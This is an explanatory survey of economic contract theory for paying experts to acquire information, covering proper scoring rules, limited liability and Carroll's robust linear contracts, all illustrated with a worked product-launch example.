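# Robust contracts for delegated information acquisition and research

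## The problem of paying for information

In delegated information acquisition, someone with a decision to make pays someone else to find information relevant to it. For example, an investor buys stock picks from an analyst, or a football club sends a scout to watch a player it may sign. Economists call the decision-maker the principal and the hired party the expert. The expert may be a person, a firm or, more recently, an AI system. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a buyer who sees the quality of an AI agent's answer but not which language model produced it or how much computation it used.

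The buyer of a forecast cannot tell from the forecast itself whether it took a month of work or was a guess. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a football club that employs a scout. The club already has the hard facts about a player, such as goals scored, and sends the scout to learn what those facts leave out. One FC Barcelona scout reported that a player's positioning was excellent and that he was always where he should be. Nobody can check afterwards whether the scout really formed that opinion, or how many matches he watched before forming it. In the field's terms, neither his effort nor his opinion is contractible, meaning that neither can be observed and proved well enough for a payment to depend on it.

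### The order of events

The running example is a company that must either launch a new product or hold it back. At the outset, the product is equally likely to be good or bad. Launching it earns the company 100 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Holding it back earns 50 in both cases. Before deciding, the company can hire an expert to investigate.

In the standard model, which the economist Gabriel Carroll (2013), in *Robust Incentives for Effort*, summarises in a page, events run in this order:

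1. The principal offers a contract, which fixes in advance what she will pay for each combination of report and outcome.
2. The expert accepts and does his research, out of her sight and at his own cost.
3. He reports to her.
4. She makes her decision.
5. At some later date the truth comes out, and everyone learns whether the product was good.
6. She pays him what the contract prescribes.

She cannot see what the expert does at step 2, so he can skimp on the work. She also cannot see what he found, so he can misreport it at step 3. He may do either without the other, and the contract has to deal with both, though it can depend only on his report and the truth that emerges at step 5.

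Step 5 is demanding because the company must learn the product's quality even if it never launches it, and must do so in time to pay the consultant. Xia (2025) points out in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* that a product's long-run profitability may take years to become clear, while the consultant wants to be paid sooner. The basic theory sets this difficulty aside and assumes that the company learns the quality in time and that a contract can refer to it.

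### States, beliefs and experiments

The state is the fact about the world that determines how well each decision turns out. In the example, it is whether the product is good or bad. The prior is the set of probabilities that the principal and expert assign to the states before any research, and the posterior is the set they assign afterwards. Since there are only two states, the prior and posterior can each be given as the probability that the product is good. The prior here is 0.5.

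An experiment is any method of learning about the state, such as surveying customers or studying the sales figures of similar products. The theory describes each experiment only by its cost to the expert, the posteriors it can lead to, and the probability of each posterior.

The posteriors must average to the prior when each is weighted by its probability. Suppose a survey comes back favourable for 80 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones, and that fifty of a hundred products are good. Forty good products and ten bad ones get a favourable result, which raises the probability that a product is good from 0.5 to 0.8. Ten good products and forty bad ones get an unfavourable result, which lowers that probability to 0.2. Each result occurs half the time, so the average posterior is 0.5, the same as the prior. The two must match because the survey only sorts the products and does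 not change how many are good.

The piles need not be equal. In the opening example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and an investigation points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent. A defendant in that group of 60 is guilty with probability 0.5, and the other 40 are certainly innocent. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. The paper also proves the converse, that every list of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some experiment. This averaging condition is therefore the only limit that the laws of probability set on what a method might reveal. Any further limit has to come from knowledge of what the expert can do.

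The company's beliefs matter because they affect whether it launches the product. If it believes the product is good with probability q, launching is worth 100q on average and holding back is worth 50, so it launches when q is above 0.5. Without research, q is exactly 0.5 and the company expects 50 whether or not it launches. With the survey, it launches if q rises to 0.8 and holds back if q falls to 0.2, so it expects (80 + 50)/2 = 65. With perfect information, it launches only if the product is good and expects (100 + 50)/2 = 75.

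All the company knows for sure about its expert is that he has a method that reveals the state completely and costs him 2 to use. If the company could run this known experiment itself at the same cost, it would be left with 73.

### Why research is unlike other work

Most of the economics of incentives concerns effort that produces something. A salesman who works harder sells more, so a commission on sales gives him a reason to work. Research doesn't change the thing being studied. According to Xia, production changes how often the various outcomes occur, but information never changes how often the states occur. Half the products are good however hard the expert works. The company moves from 50 to 75 because it chooses better. If it would otherwise have launched, it saves 50 on each bad product by holding back; if it would otherwise have held back, it gains 50 on each good product by launching.

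A payment that depends only on the state therefore gives the expert no reason to do research. If he is promised 10 when the product turns out to be good, the promise is worth 5 on average whether or not he investigates. His incentive to work comes from the gap, within a given state, between his pay after the right report and his pay after the wrong one. The principal can thus add or subtract an amount that depends only on the state without changing his incentives. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) uses such an adjustment to keep the expert from collecting a reward merely because the state was a lucky one.

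Research is in one respect easier to buy than ordinary effort. In the classical effort problem, there are levels of effort that no contract can induce. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a principal who can make payment depend on the state, and who knows the expert's cost of learning, can get the expert to do any feasible research and report it honestly. The remaining question is how much the principal must pay.

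### Paying for an honest forecast

A scoring rule is a payment that depends on a forecast and on what then happens. Under the standard definition, given by Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting what he believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower average score.

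Some payment rules that look sensible reward an expert for exaggerating. Suppose the expert reports a probability r that the product is good and is paid 1 minus the distance between r and x, where x is 1 if the product proves good and 0 if it proves bad. An expert who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it earns 0.75 when the product is good and 0.25 when it is bad, which averages 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. If he reports 1 instead, he earns 1 three times in four and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.75.

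Squaring the distance cures this. The quadratic rule pays

1 − (r − x)²

and goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging" (he wrote it as a penalty, with zero the best result). The expert who believes 0.75 and reports it now earns 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375 if the product is good and 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375 if it is bad, for an average of 0.8125. Reporting 1 gives him 0.75 on average, and so does reporting 0.5.

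The same holds at every belief. An expert who believes q and reports r expects

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

His report appears only in the last term, a loss equal to the square of his misstatement, which is zero only when r equals q. The calculation assumes that he is risk-neutral, meaning he cares about his average pay and not how much it varies. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, note that a report of 0.5 earns 0.75 for certain, and that a sufficiently cautious expert would prefer this to an honest report that pays more on average but is risky.

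The company needs the expert to do the research as well as report honestly, but Liu and Saona observe that a proper rule may still pay too little for anyone to do it. In the launch example, an expert who investigates nothing can honestly report 0.5 and collect 0.75. If he runs the known experiment, he learns the state, reports 0 or 1, and collects 1. Research raises his pay by 0.25 but costs him 2, so he doesn't do it. To make the gain cover the cost, the company has to multiply every payment by 8. It then pays 8 for research that costs 2, and the expert could have collected 6 without doing any.

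### The rule that pay cannot fall below zero

The quadratic rule is a wasteful way to buy this research. Under a simpler contract, the expert names the state and is paid according to whether he is right. If he can be fined, the company can pay him 2 for a right answer and fine him 2 for a wrong one. Guessing then earns him nothing on average, while research earns him 2 and costs him 2, so the company pays only what the research costs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove more generally that if the expert is risk-neutral and penalties can be large enough, the principal pays no more than she would if she could watch him work.

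Real experts seldom sign such contracts. Consultants do not pay their clients when a forecast fails, and many experts would have no money to pay. The theory models this as limited liability, the rule that the expert can never be paid less than zero. The company can then pay nothing for a wrong answer and a reward b for a right one. A guess earns b/2 on average and research earns b − 2, so the expert investigates only if b is at least 4. (At exactly 4 he is indifferent, and the usual convention is to assume he investigates.) The company keeps 71 after paying the expert 4, which is 2 more than the research costs him, because it cannot fine him for a wrong answer.

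This arithmetic assumes that the expert either runs the known experiment or guesses. Suppose he can also skim the trade press, at no cost to himself, and name the state correctly 51% of the time, whichever state it is. The company doesn't know about this option, so it offers the contract that would be cheapest if the known experiment were his only method, which pays 4 for a right answer. Skimming earns him 2.04 on average, while the experiment leaves him 2 after his costs, so he skims. The company then launches half the time, on a posterior of 0.51, and holds back the other half. This brings it (51 + 50)/2 = 50.5 on average, or 48.46 after paying him, which is less than the 50 it would get by hiring nobody.

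A longer list of the expert's possible methods would not protect the company, because the expert could still use one that the list omits. *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) therefore assumes that the principal knows some of the experiments available to the expert, cannot rule out others, and judges a contract by her worst-case payoff. The question is how much any contract can guarantee her.

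## From honest forecasts to paid research, 1950 to 2011

Brier's quadratic rule was one way to pay for an honest forecast, and statisticians soon found others. In the early 1950s, I. J. Good proved that a score equal to the logarithm of the probability given to what happened is also strictly proper. In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy described all strictly proper rules in a two-page note, *Measures of the Value of Information*. His result is that every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function of the forecaster's belief. McCarthy stated it without proof, according to Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) generalised the result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, and the statistician Leonard Savage published his own treatment the same year.

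### Why a proper rule is a convex curve

In the launch example, each report r fixes two payments, one for a good product and one for a bad one. An expert who believes q and reports r expects

q × (pay if good) + (1 − q) × (pay if bad).

For each possible report, this average plotted against q from 0 to 1 is a straight line. The expert does best with the report whose line is highest at his belief q. Under a proper rule, that report is q.

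Let V(q) be what an honest expert with belief q earns on average. V follows the highest line at every belief. Where two lines cross, the one that rises faster is higher to the right of the crossing, so V can only bend upwards, which means it is convex.

One can also start with a convex curve and get a proper rule from it. At each r, draw the straight line that touches the curve at r and nowhere rises above it. If the expert reports r, pay him the height of that line at q = 1 if the product is good and its height at q = 0 if the product is bad. Where V is smooth, with slope V′(r), the payments are

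pay if good = V(r) + (1 − r)V′(r)

pay if bad = V(r) − rV′(r).

An expert who believes q but reports r earns the height of r's line at q. That height is never above V(q), which he would earn by reporting q, so he has no reason to lie.

For the quadratic rule, the curve is V(q) = 1 − q(1 − q). At q = 0.75, its height is 0.8125 and its slope is 0.5. The tangent line there reaches 0.8125 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.9375 at q = 1 and 0.8125 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4375 at q = 0. These are the quadratic rule's two payments for a report of 0.75.

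### What the expert earns by learning

An expert who does no research earns V at the prior. One who runs an experiment earns V at whichever posterior he reaches, so his average reward for learning is the average of V over the posteriors, minus V at the prior. Since the posteriors average to the prior, this reward is zero if V is linear and positive if V is strictly convex.

Under the quadratic rule, V is 0.75 at the prior of 0.5. The customer survey takes the expert to 0.8 or 0.2, where V is 0.84, so it raises his expected pay by 0.09. The known experiment takes him to 0 or 1, where V is 1, so it raises his expected pay by 0.25. The gain depends on how much the curve bends between the posteriors that the research can produce. If the curve were straight from 0 to 0.9 and bent only above 0.9, the survey would not raise his expected pay.

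The company also has a convex curve. At belief q, it expects the larger of 100q and 50, so its curve is flat up to q = 0.5 and then rises to 100 at q = 1. The survey is worth 15 to the company and perfect information is worth 25. Each value is the curve's average height at the posteriors minus its height at the prior. If the expert's curve had the same curvature as the company's, he would gain as much from each piece of research as the company does.

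### Selling the expert the business

McCarthy had already applied this idea to research. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem behind his 1956 note. A weatherman can run experiments at his own expense, and his client must make a decision that depends on the weather. She wants him to run the experiments she would choose if she were paying for them herself. The solution is that she sells him her business and they make a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiment.

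In the launch example, the expert would pay the company 73 and keep whatever the decision earns. With the known experiment, he earns 75 on average, spends 2 on research and pays the company 73, so he breaks even. Because the price is fixed, he gets the whole benefit of a better decision, so he weighs research exactly as the company would if it could do the work itself.

The side bet depends only on the state, so it does not change his incentives, but it can remove his risk. Suppose he pays the company a further 25 if the product is good and receives 25 if it is bad. He then has 2 in either state after a right decision, which covers the cost of his research, and loses 48 after a wrong one.

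McCarthy noted that the contractor may be unable to afford the business, which may make full motivation impossible. He also mentioned that a colleague named Gleason had found an error in the 1956 note affecting the case with only two possible weather outcomes. McCarthy never fully understood the error. The launch example also has two states, but its figures can be checked directly and do not rely on his theorem.

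### The cheapest bonus when pay cannot be negative

Limited liability rules out a loss of 48. The contract must also reward research as well as honesty, since the expert does research only if the rise in his curve covers the cost. Multiplying the quadratic rule by 8 makes the rise large enough, but it also lifts the curve to 6 at the prior, and the company gets no research in return for that 6.

The company therefore wants a curve that is as low as possible at the prior and still rises by 2. Suppose it pays the expert a for correctly recommending a launch and d for correctly recommending that it hold back. It pays nothing for a wrong answer, since that would only make guessing more attractive. The expert then has three options:

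- always recommend launching, which earns a/2;
- always recommend holding back, which earns d/2;
- run the known experiment, which earns (a + d)/2 − 2.

Research is at least as good for the expert as always recommending a launch only if d is at least 4, and at least as good as always recommending against one only if a is at least 4. So even when the two bonuses may differ, the cheapest contract pays 4 for any correct recommendation, and the company keeps 75 − 4 = 71 as before. The expert's curve is now two straight lines that fall from 4 at either end to 2 at the prior, so guessing earns him 2, the same as he nets from research (4 − 2).

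This is a tailored bonus, because the company has fitted it to one method at one cost.

### Planning and implementation

According to *Contracts for acquiring information*, Demski and Sappington (1987) were the first to study optimal incentives for acquiring information. They divided the expert's job into planning, in which he gathers information, and implementation, in which he makes the decision. Their principal knows what the research could reveal and what it would cost, but she cannot verify that the expert did it. She can base his pay only on what the decision earned.

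Paying on output alone makes research more expensive in the launch example. An output of 100 shows that the product was good and an output of 0 shows that it was bad, but holding back brings in 50 whether the product was good or bad, so the company must pay the same amount h for every product held back. Let w be the pay after a successful launch, with nothing after a failed one. Research earns the expert (w + h)/2 − 2, launching blindly earns him w/2, and holding back blindly earns him h. He does the research only if h is at least 4 and w is at least h + 4, which means at least 8. At these minimums, his average pay rises to 6 and the company's profit falls to 69.

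Demski and Sappington's main point was that the problem of motivating an expert to plan also creates a problem in implementation, even when implementing a decision costs him nothing. An expert paid a flat fee would be content to choose whatever suits the principal, but he would have no reason to investigate. Paying him based on output gives him a reason to investigate, but it also gives him a stake in which decision he takes.

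That stake can pull him away from the company's interest. If the prior had been 0.4 instead of 0.5, the cheapest output-based contract would make the expert willing to launch at any belief above 0.4. An expert whose research left him at 0.45 would launch a product that the company would rather hold back. In the original example the two thresholds coincide only because the prior sits at 0.5, the belief at which the company itself is indifferent. (The example leaves out the sharing of risk between the parties, which was one of Demski and Sappington's main concerns.)

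### A forecaster whose costs are unknown

Osband (1989) assumed a less informed principal. His forecaster estimates the average of an uncertain quantity by making costly observations. The principal knows this, but she doesn't know what each observation costs him or how many he makes. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026) describes the forecaster as buying precision, the inverse of the forecast's variance, at a constant price per unit. The principal wants to minimize the sum of the forecast's expected squared error and what she pays for the forecast.

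To see why the unknown cost matters, suppose, in a simplified case, that a company needs a sales forecast and loses 1 for each unit of squared error. A forecast with precision p has an average squared error of 1/p. Precision costs some forecasters 1 per unit and others 4, and the company can't tell them apart. It offers a fixed fee minus the squared error, so the forecaster may end up owing money.

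A cheap forecaster minimises 1/p + p by choosing a precision of 1. His average deduction is 1 and his research costs 1, so he needs a fee of 2. An expensive forecaster minimises 1/p + 4p by choosing a precision of 0.5, and he needs a fee of 4. To be sure of getting a forecast, the company has to offer 4, which leaves a cheap forecaster with a surplus of 2. The company's total loss, including the error and the payment, is always 4.

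Osband compared two remedies for this: offering a menu of contracts and making forecasters compete. Suppose the company adds a second contract, with a fee of 2 and a deduction of only a quarter of the squared error. An expensive forecaster now chooses a precision of 0.25 and breaks even. A cheap one would net 1 from the second contract. The company can therefore cut the fee on the original contract from 4 to 3. He would net 1 from that contract too, so he is willing to stay with it.

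The forecasters thus sort themselves by cost. The company's total loss falls to 3 with a cheap forecaster and rises to 5 with an expensive one, whose forecasts are now less accurate. If three-quarters of forecasters are cheap, the average loss is 3.5 instead of 4.

Suppose instead that two forecasters, each with a three-in-four chance of being cheap, bid for the original contract, and the lower bidder wins it at the fee the other asked for. The fee is 2 if both are cheap and 4 otherwise, which averages 2.875. In this example, bidding saves the company more than the menu does, but the company has to find a second forecaster, and bidding saves nothing if both are expensive.

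In Osband's full model, Wu reports, the best payment combines a quadratic term in the forecast's error with a linear term in the error of the initial belief. The principal still needs to know a good deal to calculate it. She is unsure how much precision costs the forecaster, but she knows that the forecaster pays for precision and that each unit costs the same.

### Menus and deliberately distorted decisions

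The most general of these early models first circulated in 2011 and appears in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem* (Zermeño Vallés, 2012). The expert chooses among many levels of effort, each of which leads to its own distribution of posteriors. The principal shares the expert's prior and knows these distributions and their costs, but she doesn't observe his effort or his posterior. Both parties are risk-neutral, and limited liability protects the expert.

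The contract is a menu from which the expert chooses after doing his research. Each item pairs a decision with a payment scheme. Osband uses a menu to sort forecasters by their cost, whereas Zermeño Vallés uses one to draw out what the expert has learned.

Zermeño Vallés's first example is a gambler who hires an expert to advise on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. Suppose a bet on the Celtics pays three to one, so it is worth making if their chance of winning is above a quarter. The expert puts that chance at 40 per cent. The gambler should back the Celtics, although the Lakers will probably win. If the expert earned a bonus only when the team he recommended won, he would recommend the Lakers. With a menu of payment schemes, he can tell the gambler to back the Celtics and choose for himself the scheme that pays if the Lakers win. Zermeño Vallés finds that the best menu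 for the gambler typically includes an option of this kind, because it rewards the expert for predicting the winner without distorting the bet.

The launch example needs no such option because the known experiment leaves the expert certain, so the right recommendation is also the right prediction. If the company always learns the product's quality, the best menu lets the expert choose between a payment of 4 if the product is good and a payment of 4 if it is bad. This is the tailored bonus again, and the profit is still 71.

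Zermeño Vallés's second example is a project whose prospects become known only if someone undertakes it. The expert's pay for advising against the project can't depend on whether the advice was right, so he has less reason to investigate. Zermeño Vallés shows that the principal may then do better by distorting her decisions towards those that reveal the state. She undertakes some projects that look bad so that she can reward the expert for judging them correctly.

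A version of this works in the launch example when the company learns a product's quality only by launching it. The contract based on output then leaves the company 69. The company could instead launch a random one in 25 of the products the expert advises against, and pay him 100 whenever one of these proves bad. A correct warning would then earn him 4 on average and a guess would earn him 2, as under the tailored bonus. Half of all products are bad, and the company would lose 50 on one in 25 of those, or 1 per product on average. Its profit would be 75 − 4 − 1 = 70, which is higher than under the output contract because it saves 2 in pay and loses only 1 from worse decisions.

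Without menus, each decision has a single payment scheme, and the distortions become harder to predict. Zermeño Vallés finds that some distortion is then almost always worthwhile and may even favour decisions that reveal less.

### What the figure of 71 depends on

The profit of 71 depends on the principal having a complete list of what the expert can do. The principals in Demski and Sappington and in Zermeño Vallés have such a list, and Osband's principal lacks only the price. The launch company's list left out skimming the trade press, and that omission alone made the tailored bonus worse than hiring nobody.

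In his letter, McCarthy also considered an owner who knows nothing about the contractor's options or their costs. He thought selling the business would still work if the contractor could afford it. The owner collects the same price whichever method the contractor uses. For contractors who cannot afford it, he conjectured only that there should be a theory of when each common kind of contract is appropriate and what it accomplishes.

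## Carroll's profit guarantee when the expert's methods are unknown, 2013 to 2019

If a contractor cannot afford to buy the business, which was McCarthy's solution, the owner can give him a share of its earnings instead. Gabriel Carroll worked out how much a share protects an owner who knows only part of what the contractor can do, both for ordinary effort and for research. He presented the research version in a two-page conference paper in June 2013 and published it in full in 2019.

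### A guarantee for ordinary effort

In an example from Carroll's 2013 summary, a principal hires a worker and knows one thing he can do, which produces an average output of 90 and costs him 10 in effort. He may have other options that she cannot foresee. She pays him a third of whatever he produces.

The known action earns the worker 30 and costs him 10, which leaves him 20. He would choose another action only if it also left him at least 20. The cost of effort cannot be negative, so his average pay must be at least 20 as well. The principal keeps two-thirds of the output, twice the worker's share, so she makes at least 40 on average.

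Her worst case is that he has a free action that produces 60 on average. It pays him 20, as much as the known action leaves him after costs, and it leaves her 40. (Strictly, it must produce slightly more than 60, because the theory assumes that a worker who is indifferent does what the principal prefers. Her profit can come as close to 40 as one likes without reaching it.)

The share of a third is also the best one for these figures. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, gives a general formula, under which a share a guarantees the principal

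(1 − a)(90 − 10/a).

Giving the worker a quarter of the output guarantees her 37.5, a third guarantees 40, and a half guarantees 35. A smaller share leaves her more of the output but makes the worker more willing to give up output to save effort.

### Why a share protects her better than a bonus

A bonus can give the worker the same incentive to take the known action as a share of output does, but protect the principal much less. Suppose the known action produces 180 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 90. The principal offers a bonus of 60 if output reaches 90. The known action then pays the worker 30 on average and leaves him 20 after his costs, as the share of a third does. But suppose the worker also has another action that costs him nothing and produces exactly 90 slightly more than a third of the time, and nothing otherwise. He chooses it because it pays him slightly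 over 20 on average. Average output falls to about 30, and the principal keeps about 10.

The principal knows only that the worker will not accept less than 20. To guarantee her own profit from this, she needs his pay to be tied to her profit at every level of output. Under the share of a third, she always earns twice what he does. Under the bonus, he earns 60 whether he produces 180 or 90, but she earns 120 in the first case and only 30 in the second. Her guarantee depends on the lower ratio of her profit to his pay.

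Carroll's proof shows that for any contract, some straight-line contract does at least as well. For the bonus, the line starts at zero and passes through payments of 60 for an output of 90 and 120 for an output of 180, so the worker's share is two-thirds. This contract never pays less than the bonus, so the worker's floor cannot fall, and here it rises from 20 to 50. The principal now earns half of what the worker earns at every level of output, so her guarantee rises from 10 to 25 even though she has promised to pay more. Lowering the worker's share to one-third, the best share, raises her guarantee to 40.

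The same step works for every contract that never pays less than zero, and Carroll concludes that no contract guarantees more than the best linear one. He offers this as an explanation for the long-standing puzzle of why real performance contracts often pay a fixed share when textbook models tend to recommend more complicated contracts.

Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, give conditions under which the result still holds when the hired party is an organisation with its own internal structure. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents it alongside a 2019 theorem by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, who also find linear contracts robust but assume a different kind of partial knowledge. The result requires the principal to settle on a single payment rule. According to *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024),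 linear contracts are the best of those without randomness, but a principal who can randomise faces a different problem with its own solution.

### The same argument for research

In the research version, experiments replace actions. Besides the known experiments, the expert may have any others whose posteriors average to the prior, at any nonnegative cost. A contract's guarantee is the principal's lowest expected profit under it across all these possibilities.

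The value of the decision takes the place of output. Under a linear contract, the expert reports what he has learned, the principal makes the best decision given his report, and the expert receives a fixed share of what the decision earns. He has no reason to lie, since a report that leads the principal to a worse decision also lowers his pay.

Carroll adds a term that the principal subtracts before calculating the expert's share. Because the term depends only on the state, subtracting it doesn't change the expert's incentives. The only limit is that his pay must never fall below zero, so in each state she can subtract at most what the worst decision would earn there.

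If the product in the launch example is good, launching earns 100 and holding back earns 50, so the company can subtract 50. If the product is bad, launching earns 0, so it can subtract nothing. With a share of 0.2, the expert's pay is

- 0.2 × (100 − 50) = 10 for launching a good product;
- 0.2 × (50 − 50) = 0 for holding back a good product;
- 0.2 × (0 − 0) = 0 for launching a bad product;
- 0.2 × (50 − 0) = 10 for holding back a bad product.

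This amounts to a bonus of 10 for a right answer, two and a half times the tailored bonus of 4, which has the same form and corresponds to a share of 0.08. The two right answers earn the same bonus only because the two mistakes cost the company the same amount, 50. If a successful launch earned 200, the company would subtract the same amounts as before, and a share of 0.2 would pay 30 for a correct launch and 10 for correctly holding back.

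### Deriving the guarantee

Four quantities determine what a linear contract guarantees:

- a is the expert's share;
- B is the amount that the principal subtracts, averaged over the states;
- S is the expected value of the decision after the known experiment, less B;
- c is the cost of the known experiment.

If the expert runs the known experiment, he receives aS on average and spends c. Whatever he does instead must therefore leave him at least aS − c. Suppose he chooses some other experiment, after which the decision is worth V on average. His pay is a(V − B), and since his costs are not negative, this pay must be at least aS − c. Dividing by a gives

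V − B ≥ S − c/a.

The principal receives V and pays out a(V − B), which leaves her B + (1 − a)(V − B). Her profit is therefore at least

B + (1 − a)(S − c/a).

The term c/a is the most that the expert's self-interest can worsen the decision. He bears the whole cost of research, c, but gets only the share a of any improvement in the decision, so he will let the decision get worse by up to c/a to avoid that cost. With a share of 0.2 and a cost of 2, he would give up as much as 10 of the company's money to save 2 of his own.

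Multiplying out the brackets turns the guarantee into

B + S + c − aS − c/a.

A larger share raises aS, the expert's pay when he runs the known experiment, and lowers c/a. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when a is the square root of c/S. Each is then √(cS), and the guarantee becomes

B + (√S − √c)².

In the launch example, the company subtracts 50 from half the products and nothing from the rest, so B is 25. The value of c is 2, and the known experiment leads to decisions worth 75, so S is 50. The best share is √(2/50) = 0.2. This share guarantees the company 25 + 0.8 × (50 − 10) = 57, compared with 50 if it hires nobody.

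The formula is not exact when the share is very small, because it then allows for experiments that make the company's decisions worse on average than they would be with no information, which is impossible. An uninformed expert's recommendation earns 50, or 25 after subtracting B, so V − B is never below 25. The formula therefore gives the exact guarantee only if S − c/a is at least 25, which requires a share of at least 0.08. At a share of 0.2, S − c/a is 40, so this condition holds.

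### What the worst case looks like

An expert with a bonus of 10 nets 8 from the known experiment. The company's worst case is that he can also run the customer survey, or something just as informative, for nothing. The survey is right 80 per cent of the time, so it also earns him 8. (As before, it must be right very slightly more often than that for him to prefer it to the experiment.) The company's decisions are then worth 65 on average, and after paying the expert 8, it keeps 57.

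An inferior method does less harm if it costs the expert something. If it costs 1, he needs to earn 9 from it to match the known experiment, so it must be right 90 per cent of the time. The company's decisions are then worth 70, of which it keeps 61.

The company earns at most 65 under this contract, which happens when the expert learns the state for certain, whether by the known experiment or by some cheaper means. Its profit therefore lies between 57 and 65 whatever methods he has, compared with between 48 and 71 under the tailored bonus. With that bonus, the company earned 48.46 when the expert skimmed the trade press, and free methods that are right even less often bring its profit down towards 48.

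The size of the bonus determines which shortcuts can tempt the expert:

| Bonus for a right answer | Share | A free shortcut tempts him if it is right more than | Profit if he runs the known experiment | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 50% of the time | 71 | 48 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 60% of the time | 70 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 80% of the time | 65 | 57 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 90% of the time | 55 | 52 |

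An expert offered a larger bonus may still take shortcuts, but only good ones. Raising the bonus above 10 costs the company more in extra pay than it gains from the improvement in the worst shortcut.

The tailored bonus of 4, the cheapest when the company knows everything, is an especially poor choice here because no other bonus below 25 guarantees the company less. As the bonus rises from 0 to 4, the guarantee falls from 50 to 48, because the company pays more and still cannot count on any research. A bonus of 2, for example, is too small to pay for the known experiment, so the expert may guess and collect 1 on average, which leaves the company 49. The guarantee starts to rise only when the bonus exceeds 4.

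The company does not have to hit the best bonus exactly. Anything between about 4.5 and 22.5 guarantees more than hiring nobody.

### What the state-dependent term adds

Without the state-dependent term, the expert would receive a share of everything the decision earned. At a share of 0.2, he would collect 20 for a successful launch and 10 for holding back, even if the product was good. When the product is good, the company earns at least 50 whatever he recommends, so it would pay him a fifth of that 50, or 10, regardless of his advice. Since half the products are good, this would cost the company 5 on average and lower the guarantee from 57 to 52.

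The company could recover a little of this by lowering the share. With nothing subtracted, B is 0 and S is 75, so the best share is √(2/75), or about 0.163, and the guarantee is (√75 − √2)², or about 52.5. The state-dependent term therefore accounts for 4.5 of the 7 that the company gains over hiring nobody.

Subtracting more would help further if the expert could pay fines. In the launch example, subtracting an extra 10 from the value of a good product would mean paying 0.2 × (50 − 60) = −2 to an expert who wrongly advised against launching it. When there are more decisions to choose from, paying the expert on a shortened list of them also allows a larger subtraction, and Carroll proves that the best contract in general does this.

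### When the guarantee is worth having

Hiring the expert is worthwhile on this criterion only if B + (√S − √c)² exceeds what the principal would earn by deciding without advice. In the launch example, this holds only if the known experiment costs less than about 4.29.

If the experiment cost 10 and the company could run it without an expert, the company would keep 65. By the formula, the best linear contract for an expert with the same experiment would guarantee only about 40, so on the worst-case criterion the company would do better to hire nobody and take 50. Linear contracts protect the principal only when research is cheap compared with what it is worth, because an expert who can save more by cutting corners will give up more of her pay to do so.

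### What the company needs to know

The company can offer the bonus of 10 without knowing what other methods the expert has, what they cost, or how likely he is to have them. It also doesn't need to find out afterwards which method he used. It does need to know four things.

One is an experiment that the expert must be able to run, though he doesn't have to run it. Having that option stops him from settling for something worse. If the company is wrong about this and he can only guess, he collects 5 on average and leaves the company 45.

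The company must also know an upper limit on what that experiment costs the expert. If the company assumes a cost of 2 and the true cost is lower, the expert's floor is higher than the company thinks, and the guarantee of 57 still holds. If the true cost is 3, the same contract guarantees only 25 + 0.8 × (50 − 15) = 53.

A company that knows of several experiments can calculate the guarantee from each and use the highest. Suppose it learns that the expert could run the customer survey for 0.4. The survey leads to decisions worth 65, so S is 40, and the best share is √(0.4/40) = 0.1. This guarantees 25 + 0.9 × (40 − 4) = 57.4, slightly more than the guarantee from the perfect but more expensive experiment. The bonus falls from 10 to 5.

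The company must also know its own payoffs, because both the share and the subtraction depend on them. It needs the right prior too, which the model assumes the expert shares. If only 40 per cent of products were good, a right answer would still be worth 50 more than a wrong one in either state, so S would remain 50 and the best bonus would remain 10. But B would fall to 20 and the guarantee to 52. If fewer than 36 per cent were good, the guarantee would fall below the 50 that the company can earn by holding everything back. If more than 64 per cent were good, the company would do better to launch everything without advice. An error in the prior could therefore lead the company to hire an expert when the guarantee is less than it could earn without one.

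A principal who knows none of the expert's possible experiments cannot get any guarantee from hiring. She can instead aim for something other than a minimum profit. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, traces this approach to Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), who studied ordinary effort. Their principal knows the general form of the worker's costs but not their size, so even the largest possible profit may be close to zero. They looked for the contract that guarantees her the largest fraction of what she could have earned if she had known his costs. This contract is also linear and pays the worker half the output.

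### Is the worst case the right test?

This protection costs the company 6 if the known experiment is the expert's only method, because a bonus of 10 leaves the company 65 and a bonus of 4 would have left it 71. A principal who has good reason to think that her list of the expert's methods is complete, or nearly so, may not want to give up that much to insure against methods that probably do not exist.

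The principal may also know enough to rule out the worst case. The figure of 57 allows for a free method that is right 80 per cent of the time, and in many fields no such method exists. For ordinary effort, Carroll shows that a linear contract is still the best when the principal knows the minimum cost of producing each level of output. Her guarantee can then be higher, because she no longer has to allow for methods that cost less than that minimum.

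Carroll does not insist that anyone actually plans for the worst case. The worst-case criterion can also describe a special property of linear contracts, that they guarantee a certain level of profit on very little information. This property might help explain why people use them even if nobody has calculated a worst case.

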